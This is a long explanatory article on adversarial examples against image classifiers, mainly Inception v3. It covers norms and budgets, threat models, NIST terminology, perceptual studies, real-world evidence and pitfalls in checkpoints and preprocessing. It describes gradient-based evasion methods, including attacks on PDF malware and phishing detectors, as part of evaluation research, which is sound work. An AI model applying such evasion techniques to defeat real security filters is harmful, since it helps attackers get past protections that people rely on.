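# Adversarial attacks on image classifiers such as Inception v3

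## What an adversarial example is, and why Inception v3 is a common target

An image classifier assigns a picture a label, such as "washer" or "ostrich". An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a classifier mislabels it, although a person would still label it correctly. The difference between the altered image and the original is called the perturbation, and it is often too faint to notice. In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) demonstrated a phone app that labelled a printed photograph of a washing machine correctly but mislabelled printouts of the same photograph with a small perturbation added.

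For most of their experiments they used Inception v3, a neural network that Google researchers had described the year before. Many others have attacked the same network since.

### From pixels to a label

Inception v3's labels come from ImageNet, which contains more than 14 million photographs labelled by hand. Researchers mostly use a subset called ImageNet-1k. *Translution* (2025) reports that it has 1,000 classes, about 1.28 million training images and 50,000 validation images, 50 for each class. Researchers test the model on the validation images, which are not used to fit its weights. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the model's first choice is correct, and top-5 error is the share for which the correct label is not among its five best guesses. An annual competition on this subset began in 2010 with a winning top-5 error of 28.2%. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026)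 reports that the figure had fallen to 2.25% by 2017, against roughly 5% for a trained person, and that the organisers retired the contest's classification track.

Inception v3 takes a colour image as a grid of 299 by 299 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the image consists of 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203 numbers. Image files usually store these as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and software then rescales them, often to the range from 0 to 1.

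*Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues, 2015) describes the next steps. The numbers pass through a stack of convolutional layers. Each layer slides small grids of weights called filters, many of them 3 by 3, across its input. At every position it multiplies the values underneath by the weights, adds up the products and sets negative results to zero. The first layer has 32 filters and turns the 299 × 299 × 3 image into a 149 × 149 × 32 block. Later, the Inception modules that give the network its name run several filters side by side and stack their outputs. The grid shrinks and the stack deepens until the block measures 8 × 8 × 2,048. A pooling step reduces that to 2,048 numbers, and a final layer combines them into 1,000 scores, one for each class.

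These scores are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to 1. If zₖ is the logit for class k, then p(k) = exp(zₖ) / Σᵢ exp(zᵢ). The class with the highest probability becomes the label.

Much of the design is meant to limit computation and the number of weights. For instance, replacing a 5 by 5 filter with two successive 3 by 3 filters reduces the computation by 28%. The whole network needs about 5 billion multiply-and-add operations per image and has fewer than 25 million weights.

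To train a network, or to attack it, one needs a number for how wrong it is. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss J, which for a single correct label y is −log p(y). If the network gives the correct label a probability of 95%, the loss is about 0.05. At 1% it is about 4.6. Training adjusts the weights to bring the loss down. An attacker can leave the weights alone and adjust the image to push the loss up, and for that the useful quantity is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. It is a list of 268,203 slopes, one for each number in the image, and each slope is the rate at which the loss would change if that one number rose slightly. For an image x and a small perturbation δ,

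J(x + δ, y) ≈ J(x, y) + Σᵢ δᵢ · ∂J/∂xᵢ

Increasing xᵢ slightly raises the loss when the slope ∂J/∂xᵢ is positive, and decreasing it slightly raises the loss when the slope is negative. Backpropagation, the procedure also used in training, computes all the slopes in a single backward pass through the network.

### How large is a perturbation?

An attacker with no limit could replace the whole picture, so tests cap the size of the perturbation at a budget, written ε (epsilon). Three norms are common measures of that size. The L0 norm is the number of values that changed. The L2 norm is the perturbation's Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value.

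Suppose every one of the 268,203 values moves by 8 steps on the 0 to 255 scale, or 8/255 on the scale from 0 to 1. The L-infinity norm is then 8/255, about 0.031. The L2 norm is √268,203 × 8/255, or about 16.2. Here are the three norms for that perturbation and for two others, all on the 0 to 1 scale:

| Perturbation | L0 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every value moves by 8/255 | 268,203 | 16.2 | 0.031 |
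| 88 pixels go from black to white | 264 | 16.2 | 1 |
| One pixel goes from black to white | 3 | 1.7 | 1 |

The top two rows have the same L2 length but look nothing alike. One is a faint change across the entire picture, while the other could be a plain white patch about nine pixels across. Real attacks differ in the same way. Kurakin and colleagues allowed small changes to every pixel, and contrasted this with face recognition work by Sharif and colleagues, who made large changes to only the pixels on a pair of glasses frames.

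A budget is also meaningless without its pixel scale, since an ε of 8 on a 0–255 scale is 0.031 on a 0–1 scale. None of the norms measures what a person would notice. Kurakin and colleagues chose a limit of 16 out of 255 for most of their experiments by looking at the resulting images. Up to that limit, the perturbation looked like slight noise, if it was visible at all.

### What the attacker wants and can see

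An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a specific wrong label that the attacker chose beforehand. Older security literature, including *Wild Patterns* (2017), a review of the field's first ten years, calls these "error-generic" and "error-specific" evasion. The distinction matters more on ImageNet than on most datasets because many of its 1,000 classes are similar. Kurakin and colleagues point out that an untargeted attack may only swap one breed of sled dog for another. If a test counts this the same as making the model label a dog as an aeroplane, its results don't distinguish between two different kinds of failure.

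Attacks also differ in how much access the attacker has to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model, including its weights, and can compute the gradient described above. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't have the weights. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, divide black-box attacks into three types. The first uses the scores the model returns for each query, and the second uses only the final label. In the third, the attacker never queries the target, but builds the adversarial example on a surrogate, a different model whose weights are available, and relies on it fooling the target too. Researchers call the tendency of adversarial examples to fool other models transferability.

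### Where the idea came from

People were trying to evade classifiers long before neural networks became good at classifying photographs. Spammers misspelled suspicious words or padded their messages with innocent ones, and researchers had worked out attacks on simple classifiers, mostly linear ones. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013, put online in 2017) extended these attacks to any classifier whose score has a gradient. The attack starts from a malicious sample and follows the gradient to lower the classifier's "malicious" score, while staying within a fixed distance of the original sample.

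They first tried it on handwritten digits, where it made a linear classifier mistake a 3 for a 7, and then on a detector of malicious PDF files. The PDF attack could only add keywords, since removing them might break the file. Five to ten additions almost always got a file past a linear classifier. The attack did only slightly worse when the attackers had no access to the detector's weights and instead trained a surrogate on 100 files.

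In the PDF experiment, neural networks at first seemed much harder to evade because their score was almost flat around many malicious files. The gradient there was close to zero, so the attack stalled. Once Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulled each file towards known harmless ones, the attack could make progress again. A stalled attack is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They treated the attack as the optimisation problem of finding the perturbation with the smallest L2 length that makes the network output a chosen label, while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. An exact solution is hard to compute, so they approximated one with a standard optimiser. For AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition, they published altered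 photographs that look unchanged but that the network labels "ostrich". The average distortion was about 0.0065 on the 0 to 1 scale, or less than two steps on the 0 to 255 scale.

Two of their other findings made this hard to dismiss as a quirk. On handwritten digits, the classifier was still right 51% of the time when random noise made the images barely readable, but adversarial perturbations about a sixteenth as strong reduced its accuracy to zero. The adversarial examples also fooled other networks, including ones trained on different data. Across pairs of digit classifiers, one model misclassified between 2% and 87% of the examples made for the other.

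In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that such tiny changes work because deep networks behave too much like linear functions. Early speculation had blamed the networks' extreme nonlinearity. For example, suppose a single unit computes a weighted sum of all 268,203 values in an Inception-sized image, and for simplicity every weight has the same magnitude m. If each value shifts by 8/255 in the direction of its weight's sign, every shift pushes the sum the same way, and the total change is 268,203 × 8/255 × m, or about 8,400m. If the shifts have random signs instead, they mostly cancel, leaving a typical change of about 16m, even though each value moves just as far. This gap widens as the number of values in the image grows, which also explains why random noise is weak.

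Goodfellow and colleagues supported the argument with the fast gradient sign method, an attack that takes one step along the sign of the gradient. For a linear classifier, this is the worst possible perturbation within an L-infinity limit. The attack raised the error rate of a model that distinguished 3s from 7s from 1.6% to 99%. It also changed the label that GoogLeNet, an ancestor of Inception v3, gave to an ImageNet photograph, using a perturbation no larger than the smallest step an 8-bit image can record.

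This is good evidence that networks are linear enough for the attack to work, but they are not completely linear. When Kurakin and colleagues attacked Inception v3, many small steps did more damage than one big step at the budgets they considered reasonable, which could not happen if the loss increased linearly.

### Why Inception v3, and what it no longer represents

Christian Szegedy and colleagues introduced Inception v3 in December 2015. They reported a top-1 error of 21.2% from a single view of each image, the best published result of its kind at the time. Some of the model's developers also studied adversarial attacks. Szegedy was first author of both the Inception v3 paper and the 2013 paper on adversarial examples. He and Jonathon Shlens, a co-author on the Inception v3 paper, had also written the linear explanation with Ian Goodfellow when all three were at Google.

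Within a year, Kurakin and colleagues had tested a pretrained copy of Inception v3 on adversarial versions of all 50,000 validation images. They gave the attacker full access to the model so that they could use a single Inception v3 throughout, without having to design and train another strong network. Later researchers who used Inception v3 could save the same effort and compare their results with those of Kurakin and colleagues.

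Researchers still use Inception v3 as a target. The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues includes it among eight standardly trained models, along with three other convolutional networks and four vision transformers, a newer design. The benchmark's 1,000 test images are stored at 299 by 299 pixels, Inception v3's input size, even though they are shrunk to 224 by 224 before use. Its perturbation budget is 16/255, the limit that Kurakin and colleagues chose by eye. Inception v3 is also easy to obtain, since *PyTorch Image Models* (2026), a widely used software library, still includes it and added new functions for it in October 2026.

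Inception v3 is far behind current image classifiers in accuracy, though. Its published error rate corresponds to a top-1 accuracy of 78.8%, on a validation set from which its developers excluded 1,762 blacklisted images. The copy in torchvision, another common library, scores 77.29%, according to *MAPS* (2026). *Xray-Visual Models* (Mishra, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 89.3% for a model from Meta, using a frozen network with only a linear classifier trained on top. Models fine-tuned in full on ImageNet have scored higher, and OpenCodePapers' leaderboard *image classification on imagenet* lists one at 91.0% as early as May 2022.

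Some of that gap comes from scale. Meta's model has 2 billion parameters and learned from billions of pairs of images and text, while Inception v3 learned from 1.28 million labelled photographs. A fairer comparison is the largest model in *ViT-5* (2026), a vision transformer trained on ImageNet-1k alone. It reaches 86.0%, though with larger input images. So better design and training account for a good part of the improvement, even without more data.

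The accuracy figures are less reliable than their decimals suggest, because some of ImageNet's labels are wrong or ambiguous. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, by Peychev, Müller and colleagues, points out that the best models already exceed 95% when scored against newer sets of labels. Wrong labels also matter when evaluating attacks, because a classifier can be marked wrong on a mislabeled photograph that no one has altered.

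## Stating the threat model before the test

A threat model states what the attacker wants, knows and may do. An attack success rate means little without one, because Inception v3 may misclassify nearly every image when the attacker has its weights, but far fewer when the attacker has to develop the attack on a different network. It also helps to write the threat model before the test, because a tester who has already seen the results can choose whichever limits on the attacker make a new attack or defence look best.

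In describing the attacker's goal, the tester has to say whether the attack is targeted and, if so, how they picked the target labels. Kurakin and colleagues aimed one of their attacks at the class to which Inception v3 assigned the lowest probability for the image, so that a success would be a glaring mistake. The tester also has to say where the starting image comes from. In most tests the attacker gets a random photograph, but someone trying to get a banned picture past a filter can often choose which picture to send.

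Knowledge covers what the attacker knows about the architecture, weights, preprocessing, training data and any defence. Capability covers what the attacker can change, by how much, and how often they may query the model. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) also ask whether the attacker or the defender moves first. A defender who can retrain after seeing the attack has a much easier job than one who must commit to a model beforehand.

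Here is a threat model for Inception v3 that a reader could copy. The top row identifies the system, and the other rows describe the attacker.

| Part | Statement |
|---|---|
| System | The pretrained Inception v3 from torchvision, with its standard preprocessing. The test uses all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The defender fixes the model before the attack starts. |
| Goal | The attacker wants the model to give any label other than the correct one, and does not choose the starting image. |
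| Knowledge | The attacker knows the architecture, all the weights, the preprocessing and any defence, and can compute gradients. |
| Capability | Once the software has resized and cropped the image to 299 × 299, the attacker may change every colour value by up to 4/255 on the 0 to 1 scale, keeping it between 0 and 1. The altered values go to the network without passing through an image file. The attacker cannot touch the weights, the training data or the code. Computation is unlimited, but the tester reports how much the attack used. |

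A transfer study would change two rows. The attacker would have a named surrogate model but neither the weights nor query access to the target, and the budget would usually rise to 16/255. The sentence about image files also matters, because in Kurakin and colleagues' phone demonstration the attacker could only hold a printout up to a camera, which gives much less control over individual pixels.

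### How NIST classifies attackers

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the nearest thing to an official vocabulary, a taxonomy titled *Adversarial Machine Learning* by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025). The March 2025 edition was the latest listed on NIST's website in early December 2026. For classifiers and other predictive systems, the taxonomy distinguishes three attacker goals. An availability breakdown stops other people from using the system, an integrity violation makes it produce wrong outputs, and a privacy compromise extracts information about the model or its training data. Adversarial examples cause integrity violations, and NIST calls their use against a finished model "evasion".

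NIST also lists six attacker capabilities. Four are control over the training data, the model's parameters, the source code and the test inputs, and the fifth is query access. The sixth, "label limit", is really a restriction, because the attacker can tamper with training images but not with their labels. The attacker in the table above controls only the test inputs.

The categories for how much an attacker knows cause more confusion. NIST defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including the training data, and a black-box attacker as one with little or no knowledge, who may still be able to send queries. Gray-box covers everything in between. Under a literal reading of these definitions, an attacker with all of Inception v3's weights but none of its training images is gray-box, even though gradient attacks don't need those images and most researchers would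 call the attack white-box.

Published papers define "white-box" and "black-box" differently. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) collects definitions from security papers. The papers disagree on whether a white-box attacker has the training data, and one uses "gray-box" for an attacker who knows almost everything except that data. In one paper, a black-box attacker has no access even to substitute data, while in another the attacker has pretrained models for the same task. A tester can avoid this confusion by listing what the attacker has and treating the label as shorthand.

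### Choosing the norm and the budget

In principle, the norm should depend on what the attacker can alter. An L-infinity or L2 limit works reasonably well for an attacker who controls the whole image file and can make faint changes everywhere. A limit on the number of changed pixels is better for one who controls only a small part of the scene. But many testers choose a norm because earlier papers used it. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), which presents a public ranking of defended models, gives that reason for starting with L-infinity and L2. This is reasonable if the aim is to compare results.

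The budget must be small enough that the correct label stays correct. Kurakin and colleagues tried budgets from 2 to 128 out of 255 on Inception v3. At 128, their one-step attack reduced accuracy almost to zero but also made the pictures unrecognisable to people. An attacker with that much budget could turn any photograph into a plain grey square, so the model's failure at that budget is uninformative. Kurakin and colleagues settled on a limit of 16, at which the attacks already caused many errors.

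These are the budgets a reader is most likely to meet, all on the 0 to 1 scale:

| Budget | Where testers use it | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity 16/255 | Transfer studies on ImageNet | The limit that Kurakin and colleagues chose by eye in 2016 |
| L-infinity 4/255 | RobustBench's ImageNet ranking | Croce and colleagues adopted thresholds from earlier papers |
| L-infinity 8/255 | RobustBench's rankings for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of 32 × 32 images | As above |
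| L2 0.5 | The same two CIFAR datasets | As above |
| L-infinity 0.3 | A well-known defence for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits | The limit its developers designed it for, according to Gilmer and colleagues |

A model's robust accuracy at 4/255 is therefore not comparable with another's at 16/255, even if both papers say "ImageNet, L-infinity".

An L2 budget is even harder to carry over because its meaning depends on the size of the image. An L2 length of 0.5 spread evenly over the 3,072 values in a CIFAR image changes each by about 2.3 steps on the 0 to 255 scale. The same length spread evenly over Inception v3's 268,203 input values changes each by about a quarter of a step, which is too small for an ordinary image file to record. The budget for Inception v3 would have to be about 4.7 to allow the same average change per value.

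Some attacks don't need a budget chosen in advance. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes fixed-budget attacks, which cause as many errors as they can within a limit, from minimum-norm attacks, which look for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. It warns that an attack may do well at one budget and badly at another. If the application doesn't suggest a particular budget, the tester can state several before the test and report the results for all of them.

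### What people actually notice

Researchers often describe these budgets as limits on what a person can see. Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019) tested this with attacks on Inception v3 in *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*. They cropped 12 ImageNet photographs to 299 by 299 pixels and attacked each one with six methods at five strengths, which gave 360 images. Eighteen people compared each altered image with its original, side by side, and rated the damage from 1 ("very annoying") to 5 ("imperceptible").

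The next step was to check how well different measures predicted the average ratings. A correlation of 1 would be perfect, and a rank correlation depends only on whether a measure puts the images in the right order.

| Measure | Correlation with ratings | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 0.517 | 0.645 |
| L0 | 0.885 | 0.915 |
| L2 | 0.914 | 0.958 |
| PSNR, a standard measure of image noise | 0.962 | 0.958 |
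| MAD, a measure modelled on human vision | 0.977 | 0.973 |

L-infinity, the norm used for most of the budgets above, did worst of the 18 measures in the study. Fezza and colleagues conclude that all three norms are unsuitable, but in their results only one of the 15 image-quality measures, MAD, ordered the images better than L2. PSNR tied with L2 because, for images of the same size, it is the L2 length expressed on another scale.

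L-infinity may have done badly because the six attacks distribute their changes differently. Some move nearly every value by the full budget. Others, such as DeepFool, look for a perturbation with a small L2 length and may change a few values a lot while barely changing the rest. If so, L-infinity would be less useful for comparing different attacks than for comparing two budgets of the same attack. The study also doesn't show what happens near 4/255 or 16/255. It used only a dozen photographs, and the damage ranged from invisible to severe, which makes high correlations easier to get.

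A tester who needs to claim that nobody would notice the perturbation should show the images to people, because the L-infinity budget alone doesn't establish that claim.

### Do small perturbations matter for security?

Gilmer and colleagues asked whether attackers need to go unnoticed at all. They looked for a real product where an attacker's altered image would have to be indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling example. Someone streaming a boxing match illegally has to keep it watchable, but viewers will put up with odd cropping. A person banned from a building can wear any disguise that doesn't alarm the guards. Spammers build their images from scratch, so there is no original to match, and a thief trying to unlock a stolen phone can show the camera anything. Researchers' favourite example is a subtly altered stop sign that fools a self-driving car, but an attacker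 could knock the sign over instead.

In a "test set attack", the attacker submits unaltered images until the model makes a mistake. The torchvision version of Inception v3 gets about 23% of validation images wrong, so an attacker free to choose the photograph would need four or five tries on average. Many defences lower accuracy on unaltered images and so make this attack easier.

A defence that holds within its norm limit can also fail easily outside it. The MNIST defence in the budget table had survived many attacks within its L-infinity limit. Gilmer and colleagues ignored the limit and altered only the background around each digit, which left the digit readable but reduced the defended model's accuracy to zero. Drawing a straight line across the image at a random angle also worked well. That attack needed no knowledge of the model and found an error in a median of six queries.

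Evidence from real attacks supports the same conclusion. Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients. They then obtained data from a security company that uses deep learning to detect phishing pages. In July 2022 the company's detector was unsure about roughly 9,000 pages, or 4,600 by NIST's account. Most were unlike anything in the training data. Among the rest, the researchers identified 100 pages that seemed built to evade detection, using old tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring images.

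This is weaker evidence than the paper's title suggests. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024), which reused the 100 pages, points out that no one can confirm an attacker's method without asking the attacker. The pages were also drawn from those the detector was "unsure" about, so the sample would miss any gradient attack good enough to make the detector confident that a page was harmless. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet prove their claim.

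The other documented cases are no more sophisticated. NIST reports that in the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me recorded more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks with masks, deepfakes, or pictures and videos of other people. According to US prosecutors, a New Jersey man later used wigs to get fake driver's licences verified as part of a $2.5 million unemployment fraud. These cases fit a broader definition of evasion than the one used for attacks on Inception v3, because a wig isn't a small perturbation and may fool a person too. NIST also lists successful attacks on commercial filters for malware and email, but researchers carried those out as demonstrations.

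*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade a network intrusion detector, though it cites earlier work by Apruzzese for this. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) accepts that attackers may not compute gradients, but suggests that they could run much the same attack by trying random changes and keeping the best. If so, the absence of gradient-based attacks in real incidents is only mildly reassuring.

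Defenders of small-norm tests mostly make a more modest claim than the one Gilmer and colleagues attack. Croce and colleagues call robustness to small perturbations "necessary but not sufficient". NIST says the main reason to study white-box attacks, despite their strong assumptions, is to test systems against the worst case. A computer can also easily check whether an attack follows the rules. If a change is small enough, the original photograph's label is still correct, so nobody has to relabel thousands of images.

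Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote both the Gilmer paper and the original linear explanation, argues in a part of the Gilmer paper giving his own view that the number of errors a model makes matters less for security than whether attackers can find them easily, repeat them and reuse them against other models. Adversarial examples can allow all three. He also thinks a defence should suit the conditions it will face. In a comparison he published with Kannan and Kurakin, a defence called ALP was worth its loss of ordinary accuracy only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time and used the same attack as the test. A stronger attack would raise that threshold.

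"Necessary" is too strong for a system whose attackers can't control individual pixels, or can get what they want with less effort. But a small-norm test is more informative when the model fails than when it passes. If Inception v3 fails at 4/255, the tester has inputs that anyone with the same setup can check, whereas a pass by a defended model shows only that this attack failed under these rules. An attacker who can draw a line across the picture doesn't have to follow those rules. For a deployed product, the capability row should therefore describe what its attackers can submit, even when that is harder to score than a norm. Apruzzese and colleagues would add the resources an attack takes, including working time. In a 2021 phishing-evasion contest they examined, the winning team used the fewest queries, 320, but was the last to submit its solution.

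## Fixing the exact model: weights, preprocessing and labels

The threat model above specifies torchvision's copy of Inception v3 because "pretrained Inception v3" could mean any of at least half a dozen models. The 2015 paper described one architecture, but several groups have since published checkpoints, or files of trained weights, that differ in their weights, the pixel values they take as input and even the number of labels. If a tester confuses two of them, the model can misclassify nearly every image before the attack, and the tester can mistake those errors for a successful attack.

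### The main releases

Google published its own Inception v3 weights in August 2016 for TF-Slim, a library built on its machine-learning framework TensorFlow. *Improving Inception and Image Classification in TensorFlow* (Alemi, 2016) reported their accuracy on a single crop of each validation image. Keras, a neural-network library, and torchvision, the image library for the PyTorch framework, also distribute copies. PyTorch's *inception_v3* documents the torchvision version.

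The library PyTorch Image Models (timm) has offered four sets of Inception v3 weights under similar names. Hugging Face's *Inception-V3*, a copy of an older timm source file, lists one set from torchvision, two ported from Google's TensorFlow files and one from the Gluon library. OpenVINO, Intel's toolkit for running trained models, has a version that uses 8-bit integers.

| Release | File type | Outputs | Input | Top-1 | Top-5 |
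|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, for TF-Slim (2016) | TensorFlow checkpoint in a .tar.gz archive | 1,001 | 299 × 299, values from −1 to 1 | 78.0% | 93.9% |
| Keras | .h5 | 1,000 | 299 × 299, values from −1 to 1 | 77.9% | 93.7% |
| torchvision | .pth | 1,000 | Shorter side resized to 342, centre crop of 299 × 299, then ImageNet normalisation | 77.294% | 93.450% |
| timm, torchvision's weights | .pth, later .safetensors | 1,000 | Centre crop of 299 × 299, values from −1 to 1 | In timm's results files | In timm's results files |
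| timm, Google's 2016 weights | As above | 1,000 | As above | As above | As above |
| timm, Gluon's weights | As above | 1,000 | As above, but with ImageNet normalisation | As above | As above |
| OpenVINO, 8-bit | OpenVINO model | 1,001 | 299 × 299, colours in blue-green-red order | 78.07% | – |

"ImageNet normalisation" subtracts a fixed mean from each colour channel and divides the result by a fixed standard deviation. timm's code repository includes files listing the accuracy of all its pretrained models, according to Hugging Face's *Results*.

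The listed top-1 figures are within one percentage point of one another, and none reaches the original paper's 78.8%. Models with similar accuracy can still have different weights. OpenVINO's version scores slightly higher than Google's 2016 checkpoint even though it uses lower-precision numbers, probably because its developers trained it with the rounding applied. An attack tuned on one might not work equally well on the other.

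The weights file for a single library can change. The older timm file downloads torchvision's weights from a file whose name ends in 1a9a5a14, but the current code, in PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.inception*, downloads one ending in 0cc3c7bd. A comment beside the first filename describes the weights as "ported from Tensorflow but modified" but doesn't explain the modification. The two files may well hold the same numbers, but a paper that cites only "torchvision" doesn't let a reader check.

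Developers also convert weights that have already been converted. zeromodels' *Run Inception-V3 with Keras 3* offers weights converted from Google's TensorFlow file to timm's PyTorch port and then to Keras. MMPretrain's *Inception V3* lists another PyTorch port with 77.57% top-1 and 93.58% top-5 accuracy. Lucid's *Inception v3* describes a port of torchvision's weights and gives exactly the same accuracy as torchvision. If Lucid's developers copied those figures instead of measuring them, the figures are not evidence that the port works.

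### Google's adversarially trained versions

Papers on transferability often include three more Inception v3 checkpoints, usually abbreviated to adv, ens3 and ens4. Kurakin gives their file names in *Adversarially trained ImageNet models* and notes that Google's developers trained them on one-step adversarial examples, using ensembles of three and four models for ens3 and ens4. The code works only with TensorFlow 1 and is marked "No Maintenance Intended", so PyTorch users depend on ports.

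timm has ported only adv, and its source code points to the original file on Google's TensorFlow download server. A developer known as ylhz, in *tf_to_torch_model*, has ported all three, along with the ordinary 2016 checkpoint, and gives the same file names as Kurakin. The last column here shows accuracy on 1,000 unaltered images that ylhz supplies with the code.

| Google's file | PyTorch ports | Accuracy on ylhz's images |
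|---|---|---|
| inception_v3_2016_08_28 (ordinary training) | timm, ylhz | 96.2% |
| adv_inception_v3_2017_08_18 | timm, ylhz | 94.9% |
| ens3_adv_inception_v3_2017_08_18 | ylhz | 93.7% |
| ens4_adv_inception_v3_2017_08_18 | ylhz | 91.6% |

The TensorFlow and PyTorch versions have identical accuracy in every row. ylhz also repeated a set of published attacks on the ported models, and the success rates came within three percentage points of the published ones. This is good evidence that the ports are faithful enough for attack research. The 96.2% is not comparable with the 78.0% in the earlier table. Both figures are for the same checkpoint, so the 1,000 images must be ones that such models mostly get right.

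The three checkpoints are easy to confuse. On the page for timm's adv model, a user called showstarpro first asked whether adv was one of the two missing versions, then asked for both in *Is it convenient for you to provide Inception_v3_en3 and Inception_v3_ens4??*. Kurakin's example command in the official instructions loads a checkpoint for a different network, Inception-ResNet v2, while setting the model name to Inception v3. Anyone who copies it will probably get an error, but most of the faults below produce none, so they are harder to notice.

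### Labels that are off by one

ImageNet-1k's class list starts with tench, goldfish and great white shark. In a model with 1,000 outputs, these are classes 0, 1 and 2. Models with 1,001 outputs reserve 0 for a "background" class, which moves every ImageNet class up by one.

If the tester reads a 1,001-output model with the 1,000-class list, a correctly recognised tench is labelled a goldfish, and a goldfish is labelled a great white shark. The main symptom is top-1 accuracy close to zero, but individual mistakes can look reasonable because similar classes are often next to each other in the list.

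This fault invalidates an attack test because the measured success rate is near 100% before the attacker changes a single pixel. A gradient attack also uses the wrong label, so it raises the loss for a class the model wasn't going to choose anyway and may leave the real prediction unchanged. A targeted attack meant to produce "goldfish" will aim at "tench" instead.

If a model's first output is a background class, adding one to every label or dropping that output aligns the labels with the outputs. timm drops the output in its TensorFlow ports, using a setting called label_offset. This leaves the other 1,000 logits unchanged but slightly changes the probabilities, because the softmax no longer includes the background class. The framework doesn't determine the number of outputs. Google's TensorFlow checkpoint has 1,001, while the Keras model, which can also run on TensorFlow, has 1,000.

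Implementations also differ in whether they return logits or probabilities. torchvision's model returns logits, while OpenVINO's returns probabilities. The Keras version also returns probabilities unless the tester sets classifier_activation to None, as Keras' *InceptionV3* explains. Attack code that treats probabilities as logits will apply the softmax a second time. With 1,000 classes, this keeps the cross-entropy loss between about 5.91 and 6.91, however confident the model is. A loss near 6 on an image that the model labels correctly and confidently is a clear sign of this fault, because the loss should be near zero.

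### Pixel values on the wrong scale

Google's preprocessing code for Inception models scales pixel values to the range 0 to 1, then subtracts 0.5 and doubles the result, so the network receives values from −1 for black to 1 for white. torchvision produces the same range less directly, which causes a lot of confusion.

Its standard preprocessing applies ImageNet normalisation. For a red value x between 0 and 1, the result is z = (x − 0.485) / 0.229. Green and blue have their own constants: means of 0.456 and 0.406, and standard deviations of 0.224 and 0.225. The model then has an option called transform_input, which applies one more step before the first layer:

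z × (0.229 / 0.5) + (0.485 − 0.5) / 0.5 = (x − 0.5) / 0.5 = 2x − 1

This option cancels the ImageNet normalisation and replaces it with Google's, but it isn't always on. PyTorch's code turns it on by default when the tester loads the pretrained weights through torchvision's function. If the tester builds the network without them and then loads the same weights from a file, the option stays off. The documentation for the R version, torchvision's *model_inception_v3* (2025), also gives "off" as the default.

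Here is what reaches the first layer in the red channel, from black to white, in the correct setup and in three faulty ones:

| Preprocessing | transform_input | Red values at the first layer |
|---|---|---|
| torchvision's standard preprocessing | On | −1 to 1 |
| torchvision's standard preprocessing | Off | −2.12 to 2.25 |
| None, with values left between 0 and 1 | On | −0.03 to 0.43 |
| Values already scaled to −1 to 1 | On | −0.49 to 0.43 |

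The second row roughly doubles the contrast of the picture, and the last two cut it by more than half. Accuracy may not fall far enough for anyone to notice, and an attack would then run on a model slightly different from the one the tester meant to test. According to a developer's comment in timm's source code, the Gluon weights, which use ImageNet normalisation, also work well with values from −1 to 1. The comment gives no figures, but it suggests that a network can stay fairly accurate with the wrong contrast.

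The Keras preprocessing function for Inception v3 takes pixel values from 0 to 255, divides them by 127.5 and subtracts 1. If the tester calls it twice, the second call maps every pixel to between about −1.008 and −0.992, which makes the image almost uniformly black. Dividing the pixels by 255 before calling the function also makes the image almost black. In either case, the model gives nearly every photograph the same label. If the tester skips the function, the network receives values up to 255, although it was trained on values no larger than 1.

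Some software builds normalisation into the model, in which case the tester should not normalise the image again. An older OpenVINO guide, *Converting TensorFlow Slim Image Classification Model Library Models*, recommends building the mean and scale into the converted model because OpenVINO's sample program only resizes the image. The zeromodels example passes raw pixel values to the model with no visible normalisation step. If the model doesn't scale them internally, its input will be badly wrong, so a user should check the code before relying on the example.

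### Colours, resizing and training mode

OpenVINO's 8-bit model takes colours in blue-green-red order, while the PyTorch and Keras versions take red first. If the order is reversed, a red fire engine reaches the network as a blue one. Shapes don't change, so the model still gets many pictures right, and the errors should be concentrated in classes where colour matters. Testing with a black-and-white photograph can't reveal the fault because its three channels are identical.

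The implementations share an input size of 299 × 299 but resize photographs to it differently. torchvision shrinks a 500 × 375 photograph to 456 × 342 and then cuts out the central 299 × 299 square, which keeps about 57% of the picture in its original proportions. The zeromodels example squeezes the entire photograph into the square, so everything looks a quarter narrower than it should. timm crops almost the same area as torchvision but uses bicubic instead of bilinear interpolation, even for torchvision's own weights, according to the settings published by Hugging Face. Differences like this probably lower accuracy by a fraction of a percentage point and are hard to spot without a precise published figure to compare against.

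Inception v3 accepts images smaller than the usual 299 × 299. MMPretrain's sample code uses a 224 × 224 input, and torchvision lists 75 × 75 as the minimum size. The pooling step near the end averages over a grid of any size, so a smaller image still produces a normal-looking output.

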